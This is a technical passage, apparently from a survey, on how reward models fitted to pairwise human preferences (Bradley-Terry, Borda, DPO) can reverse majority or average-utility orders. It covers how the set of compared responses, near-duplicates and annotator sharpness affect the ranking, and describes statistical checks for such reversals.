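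The proof uses the same two terms as the pair criterion. If a is better on average, its utilities have the same distribution as b's but shifted upwards. So a wins more than half of its direct comparisons with b and does at least as well as b against any third response.

In the three-response example, the deviations are distributed very differently because people disagree sharply about the value of a, only slightly about b, and not at all about c.

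A pair can also reverse when the utilities of two responses are not independent. Suppose that b and c are bulleted lists and a is ordinary prose, with average utilities of 1.2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Each annotator has a taste for lists that shifts b and c by the same amount, and a separate taste for prose that shifts a. Both tastes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the utilities of all three responses vary equally. Because b and c shift together, b beats c every time, but a beats b only 53% of the time and c only 66% of the time. With equal weights, the direct term is 0.02 and the third-response term is −0.11, so the fit ranks b first even though a has the higher average utility and wins the direct vote.

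This kind of dependence is probably common in preference data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt often cluster around a few styles and meanings, and a person who dislikes a style will tend to mark down every response written in it.

#### Agreement between annotators

If every annotator prefers a to b and each person's ranking is consistent, anyone who prefers b to c must also prefer a to c. The third-response term therefore can't be negative, so a free-score fit always scores a above b.

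Lin and Brown (2026) apply this to safety in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. They consider people who want a simulated robot to do different things but who all dislike unsafe behavior more than they care about those differences. With unlimited data, the learned reward then ranks every safe sequence of actions above every unsafe one. In their experiments, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the reward model still scored safe behavior higher.

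They also show that a single group with a shared ranking can determine the whole order if its share of the data is large enough. For three responses, a share above two thirds is always enough. In the running example, the group that ranks the responses a, b, c makes up 60%, which is too small. Given how the remaining people divide, 64% would have been enough to put response a first. Meeting this condition ensures that the overall order matches the largest group's, so it is of little use to a tester who wants the reward model to reflect everyone.

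A response that everyone ranks last also doesn't reverse the order of a and b. Basteck, in *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, notes that in a three-candidate election where everyone dislikes one candidate most, Borda elects the majority's choice between the other two. Both a and b beat such a response 100% of the time, so it cancels out of the criterion. Any other response that a and b beat equally often also has no effect on their order.

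A third response c can reverse the order of a and b even if everyone prefers b to c. For example, if 60% of people rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, comparisons with c put b above a.

#### A condition on how the data arose

Pukdee and colleagues also describe how to generate a dataset whose win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For each prompt, one process generates the winning response and another independently generates the losing one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Conversely, any win rates that follow the formula could have come from such a dataset.

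A developer can create data like this on purpose by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The condition clearly fails when someone produces the better response by editing the worse one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong violations as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data.

This sign can produce false alarms, however. When annotators follow the formula perfectly and compare all pairs equally often, the fit reproduces every win rate, but the winner and loser of a comparison are still not independent, because a strong response rarely loses to a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that independence is also difficult to test with long texts. When a tester has several votes on each pair, comparing the win rates directly is easier.

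According to the same paper, large score gaps and comparisons that link the responses well help a reward model learn its target from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and accuracy on a shared test set ranged from 74% to 82%. The dataset with the best accuracy had the largest score gaps and good links to the test set. But another reward model had supplied the test labels, so any reversal in that model's scores would have counted as correct. Neither property helps if the target itself puts b above a, because the reward model then learns the reversed order from less data.

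### Comparing fitted with observed win rates

To check for this kind of reversal, a tester fits free scores to the votes, converts the score gaps back into win rates, and compares these with the observed ones. For the three-response example, the comparison looks like this:

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46.4% | +13.6 points |
| b over c | 90% | 76.4% | +13.6 points |
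| c over a | 40% | 26.4% | +13.6 points |

The scores underpredict a's win rate against b, b's against c, and c's against a, each by 13.6 points. The misfits form this cycle and are equal in size because the fit matches each response's overall win rate. If a does 13.6 points better against b than predicted, it must do 13.6 points worse against c, and the same reasoning applies to b and c. When three responses are compared equally often, any misfit must take this form.

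When the scores reverse a majority preference, the fitted win rate always differs from the observed one. If 60% of people prefer a to b but b has the higher score, the fitted win rate for a is below 50%, which is more than 10 percentage points too low. A tester can therefore find reversals by looking for pairs whose observed and fitted win rates fall on opposite sides of 50%.

#### The chi-square test

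Some misfit will appear by chance when the number of votes is limited. A chi-square test shows whether it is larger than chance would explain. For each pair with n votes, the tester calculates

n × (observed − fitted)² / (fitted × (1 − fitted))

with win rates written as fractions, and adds up the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula is correct and the votes are independent, the total approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The number of degrees of freedom is the number of pairs minus the number of score gaps that the fit can choose freely. Three responses have three pairs and two free gaps, which leaves one degree of freedom. Ten responses have 45 pairs and nine free gaps, which leaves 36.

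With one degree of freedom, a total above 3.84 would occur by chance 5% of the time. If each pair in the example had 100 votes, split 60%, 60% and 90%, the total would be about 27, so the tester could confidently reject the formula.

The votes are not independent if the same people judge all three pairs, because someone who prefers a to b and b to c will usually prefer a to c. The standard threshold is then unreliable, so the tester can either use different people for each pair or estimate the threshold with a simulation that keeps each person's votes together.

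The test also can't distinguish a reversal from a harmless misfit. For the earlier win rates of 60% for a over b, 60% for b over c and 90% for a over c, the misfits are about 8 points each. With 100 votes per pair, the total is about 10, well above the threshold, but the fit still ranks the responses correctly. A significant result is a reason to look at individual pairs, but doesn't by itself show that any are reversed.

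#### Splitting win rates into a ranking and a cycle

HodgeRank describes the misfit another way, by splitting the win rates into a part that a ranking can explain and a cyclic part. It uses ordinary least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to how far each win rate is above or below 50%. The cyclic part is whatever these scores can't explain.

In the example with three responses, the distances from 50% are +10 points for a over b, +40 for b over c and −10 for c over a. If a ranking explained them completely, they would add up to zero. They add up to 40, so the cyclic part is a third of that, or 13.3 points, on each pair.

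| Pair | Distance from 50% | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | +10 | −3.3 | +13.3 |
| b over c | +40 | +26.7 | +13.3 |
| c over a | −10 | −23.3 | +13.3 |

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the ranking part for each pair is the difference between the two Borda scores, regardless of the number of responses. For a and b it is 0.567 − 0.600, or −3.3 points. The cyclic part differs slightly from the 13.6-point misfit of the Bradley-Terry fit because HodgeRank uses score differences directly instead of passing them through the logistic curve.

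In the table, most people prefer a to b only because the cyclic part outweighs a small ranking part that favors b. A set of scores can't represent the cyclic part, so the fit discards it and scores b above a. This can happen even when the majorities don't form a cycle. They form one only if the cyclic part outweighs the ranking part on every pair where the two disagree, and here it doesn't for a and c, so c still loses to a.

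In this example, the cyclic part accounts for about 30% of the total squared distance from 50%. A tester can use that percentage to compare prompts, but a narrow majority can still be reversed when the percentage is small. With more than three responses, adding up the distances from 50% around each group of three shows where the cyclic part comes from. If annotators have compared every pair, any longer cycle is a combination of these three-response cycles.

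#### Misfit and more data

Pukdee and colleagues tested how the misfit changes as the number of labels grows. They trained a small neural network on artificial comparisons that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, then on comparisons altered to break the formula without changing the best-fitting scores. Going from 128 to 131,072 comparisons reduced the average error in the predicted win rates from 6.9 to 2.8 points for the data that followed the formula. For the altered data, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the network's scores got about as close to the best-fitting ones as they did with the unaltered data.

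The formula was correct in the favorable case, so the 2.8 points that remained came from the network and the limited data. A tester who finds a similar error in a trained reward model therefore can't attribute all of it to the formula. Fitting free scores to the same votes removes the network's contribution.

Comparing win rates only detects reversals of the majority order, not of average utility.

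## How the set of compared responses changes the order

The pair criterion takes its win rates from the annotators and its weights from the developer's sampling. The same annotators can therefore produce opposite orders, without changing their preferences, when the developer shows them different responses.

### How much of c puts b first

In the three-response example, a has a win rate of 60% over b and 60% over c, while b has a win rate of 90% over c. Let w be the share of sampled responses that are c, so that a and b together make up 1 − w. The criterion becomes:

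Borda(a) − Borda(b) = 0.1(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.1 − 0.4w

This is zero when w is 1/4. The fit puts b above a exactly when c makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses, no matter how the rest are split between a and b.

A developer can cross that line just by copying responses. A copy has the same win rate as the original against every other response, and it wins half of its comparisons with the original.

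| Responses compared | Share of c | Borda(a) − Borda(b) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0% | +10 points | a |
| a, a, b, b, c | 20% | +2 points | a |
| a, a, b, c | 25% | 0 | tie |
| a, b, c | 33% | −3.3 points | b |
| a, b, c, c | 50% | −10 points | b |

Adding one copy of either a or b produces a tie, so duplicating b removes its lead. Adding one copy of each puts a back in first place. Each added copy reduces c's share of the comparisons, and b's advantage comes from its comparisons with c.

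In general, suppose a's win rate over b exceeds 50% by d, and b's win rate against c exceeds a's by g. The order changes once c's share of the sample exceeds d / (d + g), which is 0.1 / 0.4 in the example above. When the majority preferring a to b is narrow, a small share of c is enough. If only 51% of people preferred a to b, and b still did 30 points better than a against c, the order would change once c made up just over 3% of the sample.

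### When some pairs get more labels than others

These thresholds assume that the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently. With other designs, the number of labels on each pair matters separately.

Suppose annotators compare a with c and b with c equally often, and a with b k times as often. The fit matches each response's predicted total wins to its observed total. If a and b had equal scores, they would have the same predicted total, 0.5k + q, where q is the predicted win rate of each against c. Their observed totals are 0.6k + 0.6 for a and 0.4k + 0.9 for b, which are equal only when k is 1.5. So a ranks first only if annotators compare it with b more than 1.5 times as often as they compare either response with c.

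A developer might also compare every new response with one fixed baseline. If c is the baseline, annotators never compare a with b, so the fit infers their order from how each does against c. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives the formula for this indirect win rate, which amounts to dividing the odds of a beating c by the odds of b beating c. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the odds of a beating b are 1.5/9, or 1 to 6. The fitted probability that a beats b is therefore only 14%, although 60% of people prefer a to b.

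Comparing fitted with observed win rates doesn't reveal this error, because the fit has two free score gaps and only two observed win rates to match, so it reproduces both exactly. More labels on the same two pairs don't help either, so the tester has to ask people to compare a with b.

Indirect win rates are also fragile when the observed ones are close to 0% or 100%. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, response x beats z 99% of the time and response y beats z 98% of the time, which implies that x beats y 67% of the time. Suppose two training runs on these data differ slightly, so that one model learns 98.01% for x over z and the other learns 99.99%. The implied win rate of x over y is then 50% in one model and 99.5% in the other. (The paper prints 96% for the higher figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

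When some pairs are compared more often than others, a tester also can't rank responses by the share of comparisons they win. If 100 people compare a with b, 100 compare b with c, and only 10 compare a with c, b wins 65% of its comparisons and a wins 60%. The fit still scores a about 0.28 above b, because there are few votes between a and c.

### When one model writes all the responses

Developers don't usually decide what share of the responses is c. They sample responses from a language model, which tends to repeat a few kinds of answer with different wording, order or length. According to Halpern and colleagues, the number of versions of each answer reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer.

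Suppose a, b and c are three kinds of answer, and the model gives them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The fit ranks a first. If the developer changes the sampling settings and the shares become 35%, 35% and 30%, the fit ranks b first.

In a real dataset, a search for duplicates won't find these repeats, because each response appears in one comparison and no two are word-for-word the same. But a neural network gives similar scores to similar text, so it effectively pools the versions of each answer and learns from how often each kind appeared. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models produce more fluent paraphrases, though they don't measure it.

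### Robustness to near-duplicates

In 1987, the voting theorist Tideman proposed that adding clones of a candidate shouldn't change who wins an election. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, with no other candidate in between. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts this idea to reward models, where the developer needs all the scores to stay stable as well as the winner.

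For any tolerance, however small, the definition requires a distance that meets two conditions. Whenever the developer adds a response within that distance of an existing one, the scores of those two responses must differ by no more than the tolerance, and no existing response's score may move by more than the tolerance. The definition applies only when the observed win rates match those of the population. With few labels, votes on a near-copy still provide useful information, so some change in the scores is reasonable.

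The standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this definition even for an exact copy. The proof uses three groups of annotators who choose with a little randomness:

| Share of annotators | Usual order of preference |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 30% | c, a, b |
| 30% | b, c, a |

Across all annotators, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. With one copy of each response, the Borda scores are 53% for a, 50% for b and 47% for c. After the developer adds a copy of c, the scores are 51% for a, 53% for b and 48% for c, so b moves into first place. The copy raises c's share of the compared responses from a third to a half, and in this example b overtakes a once that share passes about 42%.

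The majorities form a cycle here, but a has the highest average utility, at 2.53 against 2.30 for b, so copying c creates a reversal.

A developer can merge exact copies before fitting the scores. Merging near-copies requires a cut-off distance, and a response just beyond the cut-off still shifts the other scores almost as much as an unmerged exact copy would.

#### Giving crowded responses less weight

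Procaccia and colleagues correct the fit by changing the loss. They represent each response as a point in space, using an embedding (a list of numbers that encodes the text), and choose a region of that space to stand for all possible responses. A response's weight is the share of the region closer to it than to any other response in the set. They then multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses.

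They illustrate the weights with points in a square. Responses at three of the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a new response close to one of the responses weighted 0.375 reduces that response's weight to 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395, for a combined weight of 0.42. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. As the new response moves closer to the corner, the combined weight approaches the original 0.375.

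With these weights, the fit orders responses by a weighted Borda score. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this fit meets their definition if each annotator's values change gradually with distance.

The weighted fit can still reverse a majority preference. If a, b and c each represent a third of the region, their weights are equal and the fit puts b first, as before. Adding more copies of a no longer changes this order. The weighting keeps the scores from depending on how often each response happens to be sampled, but the order of a and b still depends on c.

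The result also depends on the embedding, distance measure and region that the developer chooses. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer no longer has to find duplicates, but must instead specify which responses count as close. This can be difficult because two medical answers that differ only in the dose may lie close together in an embedding, while a patient would value them very differently. The proof's assumption of gradual change would then describe the annotators poorly.

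#### The Paris test

Procaccia and colleagues tested both versions of the loss on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators. The simulated annotators had the same preferences as in the proof: 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. A second dataset added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The scores came from small neural networks and were averaged over 20 runs.

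With the standard loss, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art had the highest once the dataset also included restaurants. The pair criterion predicts this change. If the simulated annotators followed their instructions exactly, they would prefer romance to art 70% of the time, but art would beat food 30 percentage points more often than romance would. Romance should therefore score higher than art when food makes up a third of the responses, and lower when food and restaurants together make up half.

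The weighted loss gave nearly the same scores on both datasets. The original region, a cube in the embedding space, includes many points that don't correspond to any sensible answer. Procaccia and colleagues repeated the test with a region closer to the actual responses, and romance stayed first in both datasets.

The test shows that the effect also occurs with neural networks and text that never repeats exactly. But the prompts asked for a particular topic, and the preferences were designed to produce the change. Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably be more balanced, and that they don't know how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

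### Direct preference optimization has the same dependence

DPO's implicit scores also follow the Borda order, so they depend on the comparison distribution too. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups:

| Response | Value to group A | Value to group B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer samples y₁ and y₂ equally often. When y₃ makes up 2% of the sample, DPO ranks y₂ above y₁. When it makes up 4%, DPO ranks y₁ above y₂, even though y₁ is worse on average and loses the direct vote 49.8% to 50.2%. Such a small change is enough because that vote is almost tied, while y₁ does about 5 points better than y₂ against y₃. With these win rates, the order reverses when y₃ makes up 3.7% of the sample.

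Shirali and colleagues emphasize that the dependence remains even with unlimited data covering every response.

They also used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four answers, then calculated Borda scores. The third answer ranked first when all four were equally common in the comparisons, but a different answer ranked first after they moved a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others. The survey percentages are real, but each respondent picked one answer about themselves and never compared two. The example shows that a ranking based on realistic disagreement can depend on the mix of answers compared, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in preference datasets.

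### The assumption that other options don't matter

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of Luce's 1959 theory of choice, which assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. This assumption and Arrow's condition are both called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the assumption describes how people choose, while Arrow's condition is a requirement for the collective order.

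*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the answers "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people choose dog over cat, dog should still get about half of the choices when feline is added, with cat and feline sharing the rest. Under Luce's assumption, dog and cat must stay equally popular, so each of the three would get a third.

This causes a serious error when annotators pick the best of several responses. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, each query came with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. About 70% of the simulated choices went to a GPT-4 response, but the trained reward model scored GPT-3.5's responses higher. If the three GPT-4 responses split their share equally, each got about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 response got about 30%.

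In pairwise data, copies change the mix of opponents each response faces. They don't split each other's votes, because annotators see only two responses at a time. Xu and colleagues considered the flaw mild with ordinary pairwise comparisons. Their mathematical model has only two kinds of message and two groups of people, each of which likes one kind. In that setting, a pairwise fit always favors the larger group's message, however many copies of either the developer adds, so a reversal requires a third kind of response.

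Voting theorists already knew that the Borda count is sensitive to copies. Procaccia and colleagues credit a 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues with pointing out what this means for RLHF, and supplied the definition and the weighted loss themselves. No method has removed the need to decide which responses are similar. For example, exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change it, however close they are.

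### Checking how much the order depends on the set

An audit panel lets a tester measure how much the order depends on the set of compared responses. The panel is a test set with several responses per prompt, votes on every pair, and several identified annotators per pair. For each check, the tester fits free scores to the votes, changes the set of responses or their weights, fits again, and counts the pairs that changed order.

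Some pairs will change order only because they are nearly tied and the votes are noisy. As with cycles, the tester can resample the annotators, repeat both fits each time, and count only the pairs that change order in, say, at least 95% of the samples.

#### Leaving out each response

The tester deletes one response and all its comparisons, refits the scores, and records which remaining pairs have changed order. The tester then puts the response back and repeats this with the next one. With ten responses, there are ten refits of 36 pairs each.

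If annotators compared all pairs equally often, the tester only needs to add up each response's win rates to find the order. In the three-response example, deleting c lowers a's total from 1.2 to 0.6 and b's from 1.3 to 0.4, so a moves ahead of b. Deleting a or b doesn't change the order of the other two.

This check can miss a reversal that depends on near-duplicates. If the panel contains two copies of c, deleting one leaves the other as a third of the set, and b stays first. The tester should therefore also group similar responses and delete each group as a whole.

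#### Adding duplicates

Adding copies requires no new votes. The tester gives the copy the same win rates as the original, enters 50% for the comparison between them, and refits. Repeating this for each response shows which ones can change the order when copied and how many copies it takes. A change after one copy is more worrying than a change after twenty, unless the model repeats that answer twenty times.

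The tester can use exact copies to test a free-score fit. To test the neural network as well, the tester can write paraphrases, collect votes on them, add them to the training data, and retrain, as Procaccia and colleagues did with restaurants. This takes more work, but it also tests whether the network gives similar scores to responses that mean the same thing.

#### Using the deployed model's answers

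For this check, the tester samples many responses to the same prompt from the deployed model and assigns each one to the panel response it most resembles. The tester then refits the scores, weighting each pair's win rate by the product of its two responses' shares of the samples, regardless of how many votes the pair received. If many of the samples don't resemble any panel response, the tester needs to add responses to the panel and collect more votes.

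The shares are estimates, so it helps to report them alongside the threshold at which the order changes. If c makes up 25% of the model's answers, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to tell which side of the 25% threshold the model is on. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

A change of order shows that the result depends on the mix of responses, but the tester still needs the reference order to tell which result is wrong. If the reference is Borda, the tester also has to choose the distribution of responses to compare against. The deployed model's answers are a reasonable choice, because the score then measures how often people prefer a response to what they would otherwise have received.

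However, training changes that distribution. Suppose a model gives responses a, b and c equally often, and their fitted scores are 1.03, 1.17 and 0. If training multiplies the probability of each response by e raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, c falls from 33% of the answers to about 14%. That is below a quarter, so a fit to new comparisons of the trained model's answers would rank response a first. The tester should repeat the check after each round of training.

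## When a weak majority outvotes a strong minority

The reversals in the last two sections came from comparisons with a third response. When the reference order ranks responses by average utility, a reversal can happen with only two responses, because a label records which response an annotator prefers but not how strongly.

Suppose 60% of people prefer z to y by 1 unit of utility, and the other 40% prefer y to z by 3 units. Then y's average utility is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units higher than z's. But if everyone picks the response they prefer, z wins the vote 60 to 40, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores z about 0.41 above y.

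Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

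In general, y is better on average despite losing the vote if the minority's preference is strong enough to make up for its smaller numbers:

| Vote for z | How many times stronger the minority's preference must be |
|---|---|
| 55–45 | more than 1.2 |
| 60–40 | more than 1.5 |
| 75–25 | more than 3 |
| 90–10 | more than 9 |

### How sharpness changes the vote

Real annotators sometimes pick the response they value less, especially when the two are close. A common assumption is that someone who prefers y by L units picks it with probability σ(βL), where σ is the logistic function and β is the annotator's sharpness. In the 60/40 example, the vote then depends on β:

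| Sharpness β | y's win rate among the 40% | y's win rate among the 60% | y's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 48% | 51.5% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 55% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 54% |
| 1.57 | 99% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 5% | 43% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 40% |

In every row, people's preferences are the same and y is better by 0.6 on average. But y wins the vote when β is below about 1.57 and loses it when β is higher, so making annotators more reliable causes the reversal.

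This happens because the win rate averages a curved function of preference strength. At β = 1, a 1-unit preference raises an annotator's chance of picking the preferred response 23 points above 50%, and a 3-unit preference raises it 45 points. The stronger preference counts about twice as much as the weaker one. That's less than the three times it should, but more than the 1.5 times the minority needs, so y wins. At β = 3, the two preferences raise the chance by 45 and 50 points, so they count almost equally and the larger group wins.

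When β is very low, the curve is nearly straight over this range, so a preference three times as strong counts almost three times as much. But the labels are then mostly noise, and at β = 0.1 a developer would need about 3,100 randomly chosen annotators for a 95% chance that most of the labels favor y.

Cleaning up labels can have the same effect as raising β. Suppose β = 1, each annotator compares y and z five times, and the developer keeps only that person's most common answer. The weak majority's support for z rises from 73% to 88%, while the strong minority's support for y can hardly rise because it was already so consistent. y's overall win rate falls from 54% to 47%, which moves z into first place.

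With more than two responses, the Borda score similarly loses information about how strongly annotators prefer a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators make no errors and compare all responses equally often, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across annotators. Its percentile for each annotator is the share of responses that annotator likes less, with ties counting half. If an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, a response one standard deviation above the mean is at the 84th percentile, and one three standard deviations above is at the 99.9th. Tripling the distance from the mean therefore raises the gain over an average response from 34 percentile points to only 50.

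### Why single comparisons cannot reveal the reversal

In a second population, 60% of people prefer z by 1 unit and 40% prefer y by 1 unit. If nobody makes errors, the vote is 60–40, as in the first population, but here z is better by 0.2 units on average. As in the impossibility theorem from the opening section, no method that uses only the labels can rank y and z correctly for both populations.

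That theorem assumes annotators make no errors. Errors are more common when preferences are weak, but preference strength can't be inferred from them if each person gives only one label. For example, at a sharpness β of about 1.57, labels split 50–50 in both the original population and its mirror image, in which 60% prefer y by 1 unit and 40% prefer z by 3. Yet y is better by 0.6 in the original population, and z is better by the same amount in the mirror image. The same construction works at any other sharpness if the strengths are rescaled to keep β times strength the same.

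Halpern and colleagues note that the only exception is a linear relationship between strength and the chance of picking a response. If each unit of strength added 10 percentage points to that chance, y's win rate would be 50 + 10 × 0.6 = 56% for any distribution of strengths with the same average. But the relationship can't be linear for every strength, because a preference of more than 5 units would give a probability above 100%.

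A tester could also assume that preference strengths in the population are spread symmetrically around their average, in which case the vote never favors the response that is worse on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) mentions work by Aouad and colleagues that uses symmetry assumptions to recover average utility. However, single comparisons can't show whether the symmetry assumption is true, and it is false in the 60/40 example.

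The checks from the previous sections don't help either, because with two responses the fitted win rate equals the observed one, and there is no third response to remove or copy. Comparing a reward model with average utility therefore requires another kind of data.

### Asking the same person again

If the same person compares the same two responses several times, the consistency of their answers gives a clue to how strong their preference is. In the 60/40 population at a sharpness of 1.57, suppose everyone answers three times. y wins all three comparisons for 39% of people, and z wins all three for 34%. These figures swap in the mirror-image population, so the tester can tell the two populations apart. Two answers each would not be enough, because in both populations y wins both comparisons for 41% of people, and z wins both for another 41%.

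Aiyer and Shao work out how many repetitions a tester needs to rank language models by average utility. The mathematics also applies to responses. Each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each model on each task. The tester samples many user-task combinations, called contexts, and collects the same number of comparisons of one pair of models in each. Within a context, the answers are independent and follow the logistic rule with a known β.

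The best possible method needs more repetitions as the gap, the smallest difference in average utility between two models, shrinks. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, so halving the gap adds a roughly constant number of repetitions. But for any fixed number of repetitions, some gaps are too small to detect, even with unlimited contexts.

Let p be the chance that a user prefers the first model on a task. The probability that the user gives any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the results across all users depend only on the averages of p, p², …, p^d. The user's utility difference between the models is log(p/(1 − p)) / β, which isn't a polynomial in p, so two populations can have the same d averages but average utility differences of opposite sign.

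The proof also gives a gap size that can remain hidden. At β = 1, it is about 0.01 with one or two comparisons per context and 0.0004 with three or four. At β = 5, where annotators are sharper, the sizes are about 0.08 and 0.035, respectively, so strength is again harder to measure.

#### How to combine the answers

The simplest method estimates the utility difference in each context from the number of wins, limits the estimate to between −1 and 1, and averages over contexts. With one comparison per context, every estimate is −1 or 1, so the method counts votes. With more comparisons, the method is still biased. For example, if the true difference is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high. Aiyer and Shao prove that this method can need a number of repetitions proportional to 1/gap².

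One of the better methods assigns a fixed value to each number of wins. If a model wins W of d comparisons in a context, the value is (H_W − H_(d−W)) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. With three comparisons and β = 1, three wins give 1.83, two give 0.5, one gives −0.5 and none gives −1.83. The tester averages these values over all contexts. The bias shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons per context grows.

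An artificial test compared the methods on a population much like the 60/40 example. In 34% of contexts, one model was better than another by 1, and in the other 66% it was worse by 0.49, so it was better by 0.015 on average. The simple method needed 512 comparisons per context to get the order right, and the fixed values needed four. With a gap of 0.002, the simple method needed 24,576 and the fixed values needed 12. With a gap of 0.02 or more, one comparison was enough for both. (These are the smallest numbers that worked among those the experiment tried.)

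Another method chooses the number of comparisons at random for each context and gives extra weight to later answers, because few contexts reach them. It used an average of between one and about 2.2 comparisons per context in these tests, but its estimates are noisier.

#### The test based on Arena votes

Aiyer and Shao also built a more realistic population from a public dataset of 140,000 Arena votes. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, fitted Bradley-Terry scores for 52 language models within each cluster, and selected five of the models. They then rescaled the scores so that the five models' average utilities were 0.005 apart, and simulated new comparisons from the rescaled scores.

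When each cluster was weighted by its share of the real prompts, the simple method needed only one comparison per context. A harder test used weights chosen to mislead this method. Each weight could change by up to a factor of five, but every model's average utility had to stay the same. With the hardest weights found, the simple method needed 96 comparisons, while four were enough with the fixed values. The simple method still needed only one comparison when the weights were moved 80% of the way from the real ones to the hardest ones.

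With the hardest weights and 32 comparisons per context, collecting more contexts made the simple method produce a wrong order more often. With 100,000 contexts, it gave the correct order of all five models in 3% of simulations, compared with 60% for the fixed values. With 10 million contexts, the figures were 0% and 100%.

This is only weak evidence that the reversal is rare in practice. Fitting one set of scores per cluster averages over everyone who wrote similar prompts, which removes much of the disagreement between people. The simulation also used β = 1 with utilities between 0 and 1, which keeps every win rate between 27% and 73%. The logistic curve is nearly straight in that range, so preferences count almost in proportion to their strength.

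#### Limits of repetition

Existing datasets rarely contain the repetitions this approach needs. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena dataset from January 2024 in which about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. A tester would have to collect new comparisons. People who see the same two responses again may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more consistent than they are.

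Repeating a question also gives little information about very strong preferences. In the 60/40 example with β = 3, the minority picks y 99.99% of the time, and the method of fixed values needs about 50 answers per person to put y first. If annotators never make errors, repeating the question doesn't help at all.

Differences in how careful annotators are also cause a problem, because an annotator's consistency reflects β times the strength of their preference. If the minority prefers y by only 1 unit but has three times the majority's β, its answers will look exactly like a preference of 3 units. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by giving everyone the same β.

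Varied questions may be more practical than repeated ones. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical work showing that two comparisons per annotator can reveal the full mix of preferences in a population, if utilities depend in a simple way on known features of the responses. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can give a similar result. Both results depend on their models being correct.

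### Ratings and stated strength

A more direct approach is to ask people how good each response is. If the tester fits scores to these ratings by minimizing squared error, each response's score will be its average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, and it holds however much people disagree. In the 60/40 example, accurate ratings would put y ahead by 0.6.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of responses. Three to five annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, though they could say that neither response was valid.

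Overall preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. However, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. In 7.4% of samples, annotators had no overall preference even though the ratings differed by at least a point, probably because they disagreed with each other. The high correlation comes partly from the study's design, since people compared the responses right after rating them and would want to be consistent.

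Most of the mismatch probably comes from the coarse scale. A person can rate two responses 3 and still prefer one of them. This matters little for finding strong minorities, whose ratings should be far apart, but it can hide the weak preferences of a majority. If the 60% in the example gave both responses the same rating, the average would favor y by 1.2 instead of 0.6.

#### Outliers may be the strong minority

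A developer can collect data on how strong each preference is and then discard it while cleaning the data. To limit the effect of outliers, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and averaged them. Suppose three of five annotators say that z is slightly better, which counts as 1 point, and two say that y is much better, which counts as 3. The average of all five favors y by 0.6. But the three most similar preferences are the three for z, so the cleaned label records z as slightly better and omits the disagreement.

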